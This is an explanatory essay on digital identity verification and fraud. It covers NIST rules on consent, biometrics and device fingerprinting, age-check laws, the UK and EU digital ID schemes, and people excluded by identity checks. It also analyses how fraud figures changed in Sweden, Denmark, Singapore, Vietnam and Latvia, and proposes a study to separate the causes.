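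Issuers can't avoid keeping records. Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* lists a 2026 breach at ANTS, the agency that issues French identity documents, which affected 11.7 million people. With a wallet, shops and banks hold fewer copies, but the agency's database remains a target. Some of the largest reported numbers are uncertain. For example, the identity company IDMerit disputes a report that a database linked to it exposed a billion records, according to Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*.

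### Consent, retention and deletion

NIST's proofing rules limit the use of personal information to the minimum needed to establish who someone is, "mitigate fraud" and give relying parties the facts they need to decide on access. The fraud purpose is broad, since a company can argue that almost any extra fact about a customer might help it detect fraud.

The privacy risk assessment is meant to control this. Before a proofing service introduces a fraud check, it must assess how the check affects people's privacy. It must also assess its handling of document images and biometrics, how long it keeps records, any steps beyond the required ones, and the work it contracts out. It has to update the assessment when it changes how it handles personal data, and give relying parties a summary. A bank could learn from that summary whether a contractor was building up a collection of licences.

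NIST has further rules for biometrics:

- The service must get each applicant's explicit, informed consent and keep a record of it.
- It must publish what it collects, how it protects the data, how long it keeps the data by default and how it deletes them.
- It should delete a person's biometrics on request. If it doesn't offer this, it must publish its reasons.

NIST sets no maximum retention period, so a service could announce that it keeps face images for ten years and still comply, unless a law requires it to delete them sooner.

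Consent also means little if Ana has to give it to get a service she needs. NIST requires the service to tell her which information is mandatory and what happens if she refuses, but she may only learn that she has no choice. The US tax agency, the IRS, faced this objection in early 2022, when people needed a face scan by the company ID.me to open an online tax account. After protests from members of Congress and privacy groups, the IRS let people talk to an agent by video instead. Such an alternative makes consent to the face scan more meaningful, if the wait for an agent is reasonable.

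### Fraud checks that follow people around

A criminal with 50 good forgeries may pass a bank's document checks every time, but the bank has a better chance of noticing that all 50 applications came from the same laptop. NIST therefore recommends device fingerprinting, which combines details of a device's hardware and software into an identifier.

No single detail needs to be unusual. If one phone in 50 is the same model as Ana's, one in 20 has the same language and time zone, one in 10 runs the same software version and one in 100 has the same set of fonts, the share of phones that match on all four is

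1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

if the details are independent. Among 30 million phones, only about 30 would match. Real details are correlated, since phones of the same model tend to have the same fonts, so a fingerprint needs more of them to be this distinctive.

The bank can use the device fingerprint to recognise Ana even after she deletes her cookies. A fraud detection company that works for many websites can recognise her on all of them. This can undo the protection of an anonymous credential, because two shops that receive unrelated zero-knowledge proofs may still see that both came from the same phone.

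NIST also recommends analysing IP addresses, locations and the speed and pattern of transactions, and checking for earlier fraud reports about a person or device. A login from Lagos 20 minutes after one from Leeds is good evidence of a stolen password, but the bank can only notice it if it knows where the customer usually is.

The Nexus records show that even a list of scan times can reveal when people travelled and with whom. Krebs found the licences of nine friends and relatives, all of whom confirmed that they had been travelling on or very close to the dates of their scans. His own scan and his mother's were a few seconds apart because they had handed over their licences together at a car rental desk. Another researcher's scan dated from a trip to Las Vegas during which he had visited a cannabis shop. In November, six members of Congress wrote to IDScan and four other identity companies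 about the theft. They warned that foreign adversaries can increasingly infer Americans' behaviour from commercial data linked to government documents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*).

Behavioural data is even more sensitive. NIST's definition of biometrics includes typing speed, mouse movements, gait and the angle at which someone holds a phone. A service that uses these to recognise an applicant during identity proofing therefore needs the applicant's explicit consent, as it would for a face scan. If the software only tries to distinguish people from bots, it arguably does not recognise an individual, so the consent rule may not apply even though the service collects much the same data.

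The best argument for this monitoring is that it catches organised fraud without asking honest customers to do anything. Banks can keep that benefit and collect less. For fingerprints, a bank could store only

tag = H(bank's secret ‖ fingerprint)

and delete each tag after 30 days. It would still see 50 applications from one laptop, but another company with a different secret would get a different tag and could not match the two. Similarly, the bank could record that a connection passed a check against a blocklist and then delete the location. For customers who already have accounts, a passkey recognises them more reliably than a fingerprint does and gives each website a different key.

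### More services asking for proof

Cheaper identity checks may lead businesses to ask for identity where they previously managed without it. When a check required a clerk and a photocopier, most businesses had a reason to avoid it. Software cuts the cost to a few pence, and a digital identity wallet could cut it further.

Age checks are spreading fastest because lawmakers require them. At least 27 US states have passed age verification laws for online adult content. Supporters want to keep children away from pornography, which a website can't do if it takes visitors' word for their age. Critics such as the researcher Zach Edwards object that these laws send driver's licences to more and more companies with too little oversight.

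Both can be right, because a law can require the check and also forbid keeping the evidence. Few do. Craig Keefner of The Industry Group gives several examples in Krebs on Security's December report:

| State | What the law requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Illinois** | cannabis shops must scan every customer's ID electronically | any limit on how long they keep the image |
| **Texas** | companies must destroy biometric identifiers within a year | photographs of licences |
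| **Washington** | companies may keep biometric identifiers only as long as reasonably necessary | photographs of licences |
| **Arizona** | adult websites may not keep the evidence of an age check | shops that check ID at a counter |

Frequent identity checks may also make phishing easier. Someone who shows their licence to three websites a week will not find it strange when a fake site asks for it.

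The United Kingdom had a national argument about where digital ID might lead. In September 2025, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital ID that everyone would need by 2029 to prove their right to work. The government said it would make illegal working harder, expose forged documents and produce data on which employers were carrying out checks. Critics could object that employers who already ignore the law would not ask for a digital ID either, but a record of who had checked would help officials find those who hadn't.

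Opponents of the UK's digital ID scheme feared that a compulsory ID would lead to more surveillance. Nearly 3 million people signed a petition against the scheme, which was projected to cost £1.8 billion over three years, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that the ID could also have been used for gym memberships and parcel collections. Those uses would have been optional, but they illustrate the critics' concern that people would end up showing a government ID for things that had never required one.

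The government dropped the compulsory part in January 2026. In July, Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, cancelled the whole scheme, which a cross-party committee of lawmakers had called a "fiasco" (Reuters, *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme*, 2026). His spokesperson said the time and resources would go to priorities such as the cost of living (AFP, *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme*, 2026).

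Employers still have to check that new staff may work in the UK. The Institute for Government, a think tank, presumes that these checks will still become digital and that the government will continue with its shared login and wallet app. Biometric Update reports that the institute also presumes private companies, not the government, will issue the digital IDs for the checks. Cancelling the national ID scheme may therefore have little effect on how often people have to prove who they are. It could also leave more of the data with private companies, which would need the same limits as a government on how long they keep it.

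The EU allows wide use of its digital identity wallet but tries to prevent pressure to use it. Under the 2024 identity regulation, people who don't want a wallet must not be denied public or private services or jobs, or otherwise be disadvantaged, and they must be able to identify themselves by other existing means. A service that accepts the wallet may request only the data it has registered to request, and it must accept a pseudonym unless the law requires it to identify the user.

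These rules are stronger than a promise that the wallet is voluntary, but much depends on how regulators interpret "disadvantage". For example, a bank might open an account in two minutes with a wallet but take two weeks by post, and regulators would have to decide whether that counts. Registration prevents a gym from asking for more data than it declared, but the gym could still declare that it needs a name and birth date. Data protection authorities would have to challenge that under the EU's general privacy law.

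### People the checks turn away

Honest people fail identity checks for different reasons. Some have no passport or driving licence, some have an old phone or share one, and some have faces that the software handles badly. Fraud checks can add to the problem, because a family applying for four accounts on one tablet can look like a criminal using four forged identities, and someone who has just bought a first phone has no history for the bank to check.

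NIST limits one of these causes. Face-matching software may perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population. If the software fails to match 0.6% of genuine users overall, the highest permitted rate for any group is

0.006 × 1.25 = 0.0075

or 0.75%. In 100,000 attempts by genuine users, that means at most 750 failures for the group, compared with 600 for the population as a whole. The same limit applies to false matches, where 0.0001 overall allows at most 0.000125 for a group. Those errors don't lock anyone out, but they make members of the group easier to impersonate.

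The service must consider sex, age and skin tone where they affect performance, and must use one fixed match threshold for everyone. It can't lower the threshold only for a group whose members often fail to match. Lowering it for everyone would let in more impostors, so the service may have to find better software.

The face-matching limit is strict, but it covers a fairly small source of failures. Liveness checks could create a much larger gap between groups, and NIST does not cap their false rejections. If a liveness check rejected 5% of all applicants and 8% of older ones, the difference would be 3,000 people in 100,000, which is 20 times the 150 allowed in the face-matching example. Averages for broad groups can also hide high rejection rates among people with facial injuries or disabilities that affect movement, because there may be too few of them to affect the figures.

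NIST recommends trusted referees for people who can't get through the normal process. These trained staff may weigh the evidence and approve someone who lacks the usual proof. NIST's examples of people who may need a referee include disabled and homeless people, victims of identity theft, people displaced by a disaster and children. NIST also recommends accepting applicant references, who are people who can vouch for an applicant's identity or circumstances.

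Referees can help many people, but they make the check somewhat less secure. In the example of the bank with 10,000 applicants, the document check rejected 990 honest people and 90 criminals. If referees reviewed them all and approved 95% of the honest people and 10% of the criminals, about 940 honest people and nine criminals would get past the document check. Those nine might succeed by telling a convincing story, as criminals do when they call a help desk. NIST requires training for referees, and those who compare faces must practise on realistic cases such as relatives and lookalikes. If a referee reviews someone who failed a fraud check, the service must show the referee a summary of the results.

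Referees also have to be available. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that people applying for unemployment benefits in some states had waited an average of more than four hours for a video call with ID.me. A parent with a job and a prepaid phone may not be able to wait that long. NIST recommends referees but doesn't require them, so a service can follow its guidelines without offering any.

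People without a suitable device can't use a video call either, so they need an office, a post office counter or a paper document that relying parties still accept. This matters most when the service is essential. Bangor University (2026) argued that a compulsory digital ID for work would in effect have excluded people from the labour force. The British government had promised to cater for people who couldn't use a smartphone, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions physical alternatives. Offline routes cost money to run, and criminals will try them too. But a visit in person is harder to fake than a selfie, so an office can serve people without phones and also check identity more strictly.

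### Less intrusive substitutes

Some anti-fraud measures can be replaced by alternatives that work nearly as well and use less data, but others, such as checking whether the same face appears under several names, do not yet have a good substitute.

| Measure | Data it needs | Less intrusive substitute |
|---|---|---|
| **Licence scan to check age** | the whole licence, often as a stored image | an "over 18" proof from a wallet, or a scanner that keeps only the answer |
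| **Document photo and selfie to open an account** | images of the document and face | a signed credential; for people without one, a check in person and a written description of the document |
| **Search for one face among all customers** | a face image from every customer | none that works as widely; a credential limited to one per person could stop duplicate accounts if enough people had one |
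| **Device fingerprint** | details of the hardware and software | a passkey for existing customers; for new ones, a tag that only one bank can calculate and soon deletes |
| **Location and connection check** | connection address, location and past logins | a blocklist check that stores only the result; this misses some unusual logins |
| **Analysis of typing and movement** | a record of how someone uses the device | a passkey for sign-ins and large payments; limits on repeated attempts for bots |
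| **Check for a recently moved phone number** | the number and its history | a yes-or-no answer from the mobile operator, or a sign-in method that does not use the number |
| **Shared fraud records** | names, devices and suspected fraud | confirmed cases only, with an expiry date and a way to correct mistakes; this gives later warnings |
| **Death-record check** | name, birth date and often a government number | a yes-or-no answer from the official register |

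## What happened to fraud where digital ID is widely used

Digital identity systems can reduce privacy and exclude some people, which is easier to accept if they also reduce fraud. Sweden, Denmark, Singapore and Vietnam all have widely used national systems, and all four have recently reported falls in at least some kinds of fraud. But banks, police and phone companies were introducing their own measures at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of each fall the identity system caused.

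Better identity checks should reduce account takeovers and new-account fraud, in which a criminal opens an account or takes out a loan in someone else's name. Counting authorised fraud separately helps, because a deceived customer can still pass these checks.

### Sweden: approving a stranger's sign-in

Swedish banks issue BankID, an app for signing in and signing documents. It had 8.5 million users in early 2024, including 99.4% of people aged 18 to 67, according to *Motverka bedrägerier*, a presentation on BankID and fraud (Bergqvist, 2024).

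Until May 2024, a website could start a BankID sign-in from a personal identity number, which is easy to look up in Sweden. A criminal could phone someone, claim to be from their bank and type their number into the bank's real login page. The victim would then get a request on their phone to approve the sign-in, and approving it let the criminal into their account. Bergqvist also describes callers who got victims to help issue a new BankID, which the callers could then use without the victim.

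A stolen identity can also lead to new-account fraud. In a case before ARN, Sweden's consumer complaints board (*Ärendereferat 2023-00686*), somebody used a woman's BankID to open an account in her name at a second bank. They moved SEK 50,000 into it and spent all but SEK 76 of it in Spain with the account's virtual card. She contacted the bank 17 days after the account was opened, when a physical card she had not ordered arrived in the post.

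BankID (2023) gave all its customers until 1 May 2024 to stop using personal numbers to start sign-ins. When a user signs in on a device other than their phone, the website must now show an animated QR code for them to scan with the phone. A caller who knows only the victim's personal number can no longer make a sign-in request appear on the victim's phone. The criminal must now show the victim a live code, for instance by copying it to a fake website, as in the relay attack on wallets.

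In the same month, Swedish banks launched a joint programme against fraud. According to a fact sheet from the banks' association, Finance Sweden, it included delayed payments and additional limits on amounts, and customers sometimes also had to show a passport or national identity card. BankID had also developed a check that compares a person's face with the picture in their passport or identity card when they get a new BankID remotely.

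The Swedish Police Authority's *Brottsvinsterna för bedrägeribrottsligheten 2025* (2026) gives figures for vishing, or phone fraud by callers who pose as banks, companies or public authorities:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported attempts that failed** | 862 | 7,764 | 14,994 | 20,543 | 23,393 | 25,199 |
| **Criminals' proceeds (SEK million)** | 157 | 339 | 619 | 708 | 425 | 320 |

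Proceeds fell by 55% between 2023 and 2025, even though people reported 23% more failed attempts. The number of victims who lost more than SEK 1 million fell from 87 to 28.

Finance Sweden's *Threat assessment for Sweden's banks* (2026) counts 32,844 reported vishing offences in 2025, including failed attempts, and says the number had hardly changed in two years. If the total was about the same in 2023, successful frauds fell from roughly 12,300 to 7,600, and the average loss fell from about SEK 58,000 to SEK 42,000. The new QR codes could explain some of the drop in successful frauds, and limits on amounts could explain the smaller losses. Payment delays could have contributed to both, since a victim who notices the fraud in time may lose nothing.

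Finance Sweden writes that the police consider the banks' programme the main reason for the fall. But the police's own report lists several measures that may have helped and concludes that nobody can isolate the effect of any of them, because they ran at the same time and without control groups. A year earlier, the Swedish Police Authority (2025) had suggested that the unstable economy might also have played a part.

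### Which kinds of fraud make the most money in Sweden

The table below sorts the police's estimates of criminal proceeds into broader groups. The amounts are in millions of kronor, with the share of the year's total in brackets:

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse of someone else's identity** | 659 (16%) | 382 (5%) | 524 (9%) |
| **Card fraud** | 361 (9%) | 468 (6%) | 412 (7%) |
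| **Vishing** | 157 (4%) | 708 (9%) | 320 (6%) |
| **Scams in which the victim usually pays** | 1,711 (41%) | 3,426 (46%) | 2,829 (50%) |
| **Other fraud** | 1,336 (32%) | 2,493 (33%) | 1,608 (28%) |
| **Total** | 4,222 | 7,477 | 5,692 |

The fourth row combines investment, romance, invoice and classified-ad scams with fraud by criminals posing as company executives. The police list SEK 302 million for classified-ad fraud in 2025, but their own total, percentage share and growth rate all imply about SEK 236 million, so the table uses the lower figure.

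Between 2020 and 2025, proceeds from identity misuse fell by a fifth, while proceeds from scams in which the victim usually pays rose by 65%. This is consistent with identity checks working and criminals turning to deceiving customers instead, but the groups don't fit that explanation neatly because vishing includes both takeovers and payments that victims make themselves. "Other fraud" also mixes relatives' use of someone's BankID without permission with forged contracts and unpaid loans.

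The clearest change in new-account fraud came in 2023, when proceeds from loans and credit purchases in other people's names fell from SEK 414 million to SEK 114 million. That January, Sweden began requiring strong customer authentication for online purchases by invoice, according to the Riksbank's *Banks have a major responsibility for consumer protection* (2024). Strong customer authentication is the EU's term for a sign-in or payment approval that uses two kinds of factor. The timing is consistent with the requirement reducing fraud, but proceeds rose again to SEK 274 million in 2024, so either the benefit was partly temporary or 2023 was an unusually good year.

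The answer also depends on whether one counts cases or money. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial regulator, reports in its *Konsumentskyddsrapport 2026* (2026) that unauthorised payments made up about 80% of payment fraud cases in the first half of 2025. But frauds in which criminals manipulated customers into paying accounted for about 65% of the money lost. On those figures, the average manipulated customer lost at least seven times as much as the average victim of an unauthorised payment. A measure that stopped half of all unauthorised payments would cut the number of cases by 40% but the losses by less than 18%.

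The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank also found that strong customer authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that fraudsters are increasingly manipulating payers.

### Denmark: a fall in almost everything

Danes use MitID to sign in to their banks and public services. In 2025, they reported 9,538 cases of phishing by email, text or phone, down 36% from 14,925 in 2024, according to the Danish Police's *Årsrapport om it-relateret økonomisk kriminalitet anmeldt i 2025*. Reports of misused access to online services, the category closest to account takeover, fell 37%, from 1,789 to 1,124.

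This looks like good news for MitID until one compares it with other kinds of fraud:

| Reports to Danish police | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misused access to services** | 1,789 | 1,124 | −37% |
| **Scams that contact private individuals** | 8,205 | 4,687 | −43% |
| **Misused card details** | 8,037 | 5,749 | −28% |
| **Credit fraud** | 1,319 | 1,052 | −20% |
| **Fraud in buying and selling** | 12,540 | 10,397 | −17% |

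Reports of fraud in buying and selling also fell, although a safer login does not stop a dishonest seller from keeping the money and sending nothing. Something else must have reduced either fraud or willingness to report it. Reports of misused access fell by more, and MitID may explain some of the difference, but these categories do not show which cases involved MitID. The police warn against reading the 2025 figures as a consistent trend.

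### Singapore: fewer text-message codes

Singpass is Singapore's government login, which many private companies also accept. Users can sign in with a QR code, a face check or a text-message code. A linked service, Myinfo, fills in application forms with personal details from government records, so someone who controls another person's Singpass may be able to open a bank account quickly. In 2025, the authorities closed more than 4,600 financial accounts that criminals had created with Myinfo, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The police also made six arrests over the illegal sale of Singpass accounts, so not every misused identity was stolen.

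In most phishing cases in 2025, victims unknowingly gave criminals their card details and a code. By early 2026, the major banks had stopped using text-message codes to approve card payments by customers who have a digital token, a feature of the bank's app that approves transactions. They also made it harder to add a card to a new phone's payment app.

The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) allows a comparison of two half-years:

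| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing cases** | 3,772 | 3,104 | −18% |
| **Phishing losses** | S$30.0 million | S$9.6 million | −68% |
| **Scam cases in which the victim made the transfer** | about 15,480 | about 13,590 | −12% |
| **All other scam cases** | about 4,160 | about 3,230 | −22% |

The last two rows come from multiplying the total number of scams by the share in which victims made the transfer. That share rose from 78.8% to 80.8% even though authorised fraud fell, because other scams fell faster.

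Phishing losses in 2025 were S$39.9 million, of which about S$9.9 million came in the second half of the year. Most of the improvement had therefore happened by the end of 2025, and losses barely changed after that. Singpass passkeys cannot explain any of the improvement, because they were introduced on 1 July 2026. They are still in a test phase for iPhone users, and text-message codes remain available.

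In 2025, phishing losses fell by S$19.5 million compared with 2024, while losses to criminals posing as government officials rose by S$91.6 million. These impersonation cases more than doubled, to 3,363. They typically begin with a call from someone claiming to work for a bank or phone company, who transfers the victim to a supposed official. The "official" accuses the victim of money laundering and offers a "safe" account for their money.

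Losses to scammers posing as officials then fell by almost a third in the first half of 2026. The police credit many measures, including blocked calls from abroad, tighter rules for online platforms, restrictions on people who lend criminals their accounts, and longer waits before customers can raise their payment limits. Courts have also been able to sentence scammers to caning since December 2025. Because so much changed at once, it is hard to tell how much any one measure contributed to the fall.

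### Vietnam: a face check for larger transfers

Since 1 July 2024, Vietnamese banks have had to check a customer's biometrics, usually their face, before a transfer of more than VND 10 million (about $400), or once their transfers exceed VND 20 million in a day. One aim is to stop people from renting or selling their accounts to criminals, according to Deposit Insurance of Vietnam's *Strengthening protection of customers using banking services*.

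The face check does little to protect a victim who has been talked into paying, but it can still reduce this kind of authorised fraud by making the money harder to collect. The money usually goes to an account that a criminal has rented from someone else, and that person must now pass the face check before a large sum can be moved out.

In August 2024, about 50% fewer customers lost money to scams than in an average month from January to July, and 72% fewer accounts received stolen money, according to Viet Nam News' *Fraudulent accounts drop by 72 per cent after biometric authentication campaign*. VietNamNet (2024) puts the remaining number of such accounts at 682, which implies an earlier average of about 2,400 a month.

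One month is too short to establish a trend, and the average it was compared with includes July, when the rule was already in force. If fraud halved immediately and stayed at that level, the comparison would show a fall of only 46%, so including July would understate the rule's effect. A bigger problem is that reports differ on what the central bank measured. Viet Nam News' *Banking scam cases dropped sharply after biometric authentication application* applies the 50% figure to losses instead of cases and gives 2023 as the comparison year.

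The Investor's *Nationwide banking data 'cleanup' boosts digital payment security* reports later central bank figures, in which fraud cases involving individuals were 59% below their level before July 2024 and accounts receiving stolen money were 52% below theirs. If these figures are comparable with the earlier ones, cases had fallen further, but the number of receiving accounts had risen by about 70% since August 2024, from 28% of the level before July 2024 to 48%. Criminals may have found new ways to obtain usable accounts.

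Banks were also checking customer records against chip-based identity cards and the national identity app. They updated the records of more than 120 million people, which probably exposed many accounts under false names. Both measures were part of the same identity programme, but the face check alone may not explain the improvement.

Criminals can get around the rule in several ways. Someone who has phished a login can still send up to VND 20 million a day in small transfers without a face check. Emptying an account holding VND 100 million this way would take five days, which gives the bank and the customer time to notice. Other criminals try to fool the face check itself. In May 2025, Vietnamese police announced the arrest of a group accused of using AI-generated faces to get past banks' checks while laundering about VND 1 trillion (nearly $40 million).

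### Where the criminals went

Criminals may respond to a defence by changing their methods or victims, as they may have done in Britain by moving to international payments. This displacement can make the defence look more successful than it is.

Finance Sweden thinks the more sophisticated fraudsters have moved from consumers to businesses because it has become harder to take large sums from personal accounts. Police figures partly support this. In cases where criminals posing as executives took more than SEK 1 million, total losses rose from SEK 19 million in 2023 to SEK 161 million in 2025. However, one case accounts for at least SEK 51 million of the 2025 total, and proceeds from all such fraud, including smaller cases, fell from SEK 329 million to SEK 214 million.

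Other criminals have started stealing BankIDs in person. Finance Sweden describes fraudsters who find out a victim's security code and then borrow their phone, for example from a taxi driver or a young person in a bar. They use the BankID on that phone to activate another on their own. The QR code doesn't stop them, because they have the victim's phone in hand. Even if all call-centre fraudsters switched to this method, there would probably be fewer victims, because a thief in a bar can rob only a few people a night, while a call centre can try thousands.

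In Singapore, some scam victims now hand over valuables instead of making a transfer that a bank could stop. Police recorded at least 131 cases involving gold bars in 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). That is only about one scam in 285, but the amounts can be large and gold is harder to trace.

Displacement to other types of fraud did not cancel out the gains in Sweden. Total fraud proceeds there fell by SEK 1.8 billion between 2023 and 2025, far more than the SEK 388 million fall in vishing.

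### How the counting changes the answer

Latvia's official figures for fraud in 2025 differ on whether losses rose or fell. Police recorded losses of at least €23.7 million, up from €16 million in 2024, according to BB.LV's *Minus 24 million euros* (2026). The Bank of Latvia found that fraudulent payments fell by 10% to €10.7 million, as summarised in RegAlert's *Fraud in Payments* (2026). These figures can both be right because the police also count jewellery, cryptocurrency and the proceeds of homes that victims sold, while the central bank counts payments. If criminals switched from bank transfers to taking jewellery, the central bank's figure would fall but the police figure would not.

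The Bank of Latvia also found that 89% of fraudulent electronic payments had passed secure authentication, and concluded that criminals mainly manipulate payers. That is probably true, but the 89% does not prove it, because a payment also passes when a criminal relays a code that the victim entered on a fake website. A passkey could stop that kind of takeover.

Later corrections can also change a trend. Singapore's police first put scam losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, according to MustShareNews' *Scam cases in S’pore drop by 26% in first half of 2025* (2025). A year later they raised that figure to S$500.2 million and reported that losses had fallen 17.9% from it, to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026. If the 2026 figure also rises by 10% as late reports come in, the fall will be about 10%.

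Reporting habits also affect fraud figures. Swedish police think the growing number of reported vishing attempts may partly reflect greater public awareness and better warnings. A campaign that teaches people to recognise and report scams could therefore prevent losses while making fraud appear to rise.

### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would compare similar people with and without the new protection over the same months. Singapore is well placed to run one, because Singpass is offering passkeys to iPhone users before Android users. Both groups live under the same laws, use the same banks and get the same warnings.

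Suppose that account takeovers per 100,000 users changed like this:

| | Before passkeys | After iPhone users get them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **iPhone users** | 40 | 24 | −40% |
| **Android users** | 60 | 48 | −20% |

Passkeys reduced account takeovers by an estimated 25%. Takeovers fell by 40% among iPhone users after they got passkeys, but they also fell by 20% among Android users, who did not have them. If iPhone users had followed the Android trend, they would have had 32 takeovers instead of 24.

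Researchers should include every iPhone user who was offered a passkey, not only those who set one up, because early adopters of security features may already be more careful. They should also check that iPhone and Android users had followed similar trends beforehand. iPhone users may be richer or use different apps, and a new kind of Android malware could distort the comparison.

To detect displacement, the study should record every fraud against the same people, including payments they made themselves and valuables they handed over. If takeovers fell by eight per 100,000 but authorised frauds rose by eight, passkeys would have changed the method of fraud without reducing the number of victims. The amounts lost would show whether victims still lost less money. Each group's losses should be counted after the same delay, so that late reporting doesn't make the more recent period look better.

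Vietnamese banks already have data that could show whether criminals are avoiding the face check. If they are, fraudulent transfers should have become more common just below VND 10 million since July 2024 and rarer just above it. A fall on both sides of the limit would suggest that something else, such as the clean-up of customer records, was also reducing fraud.
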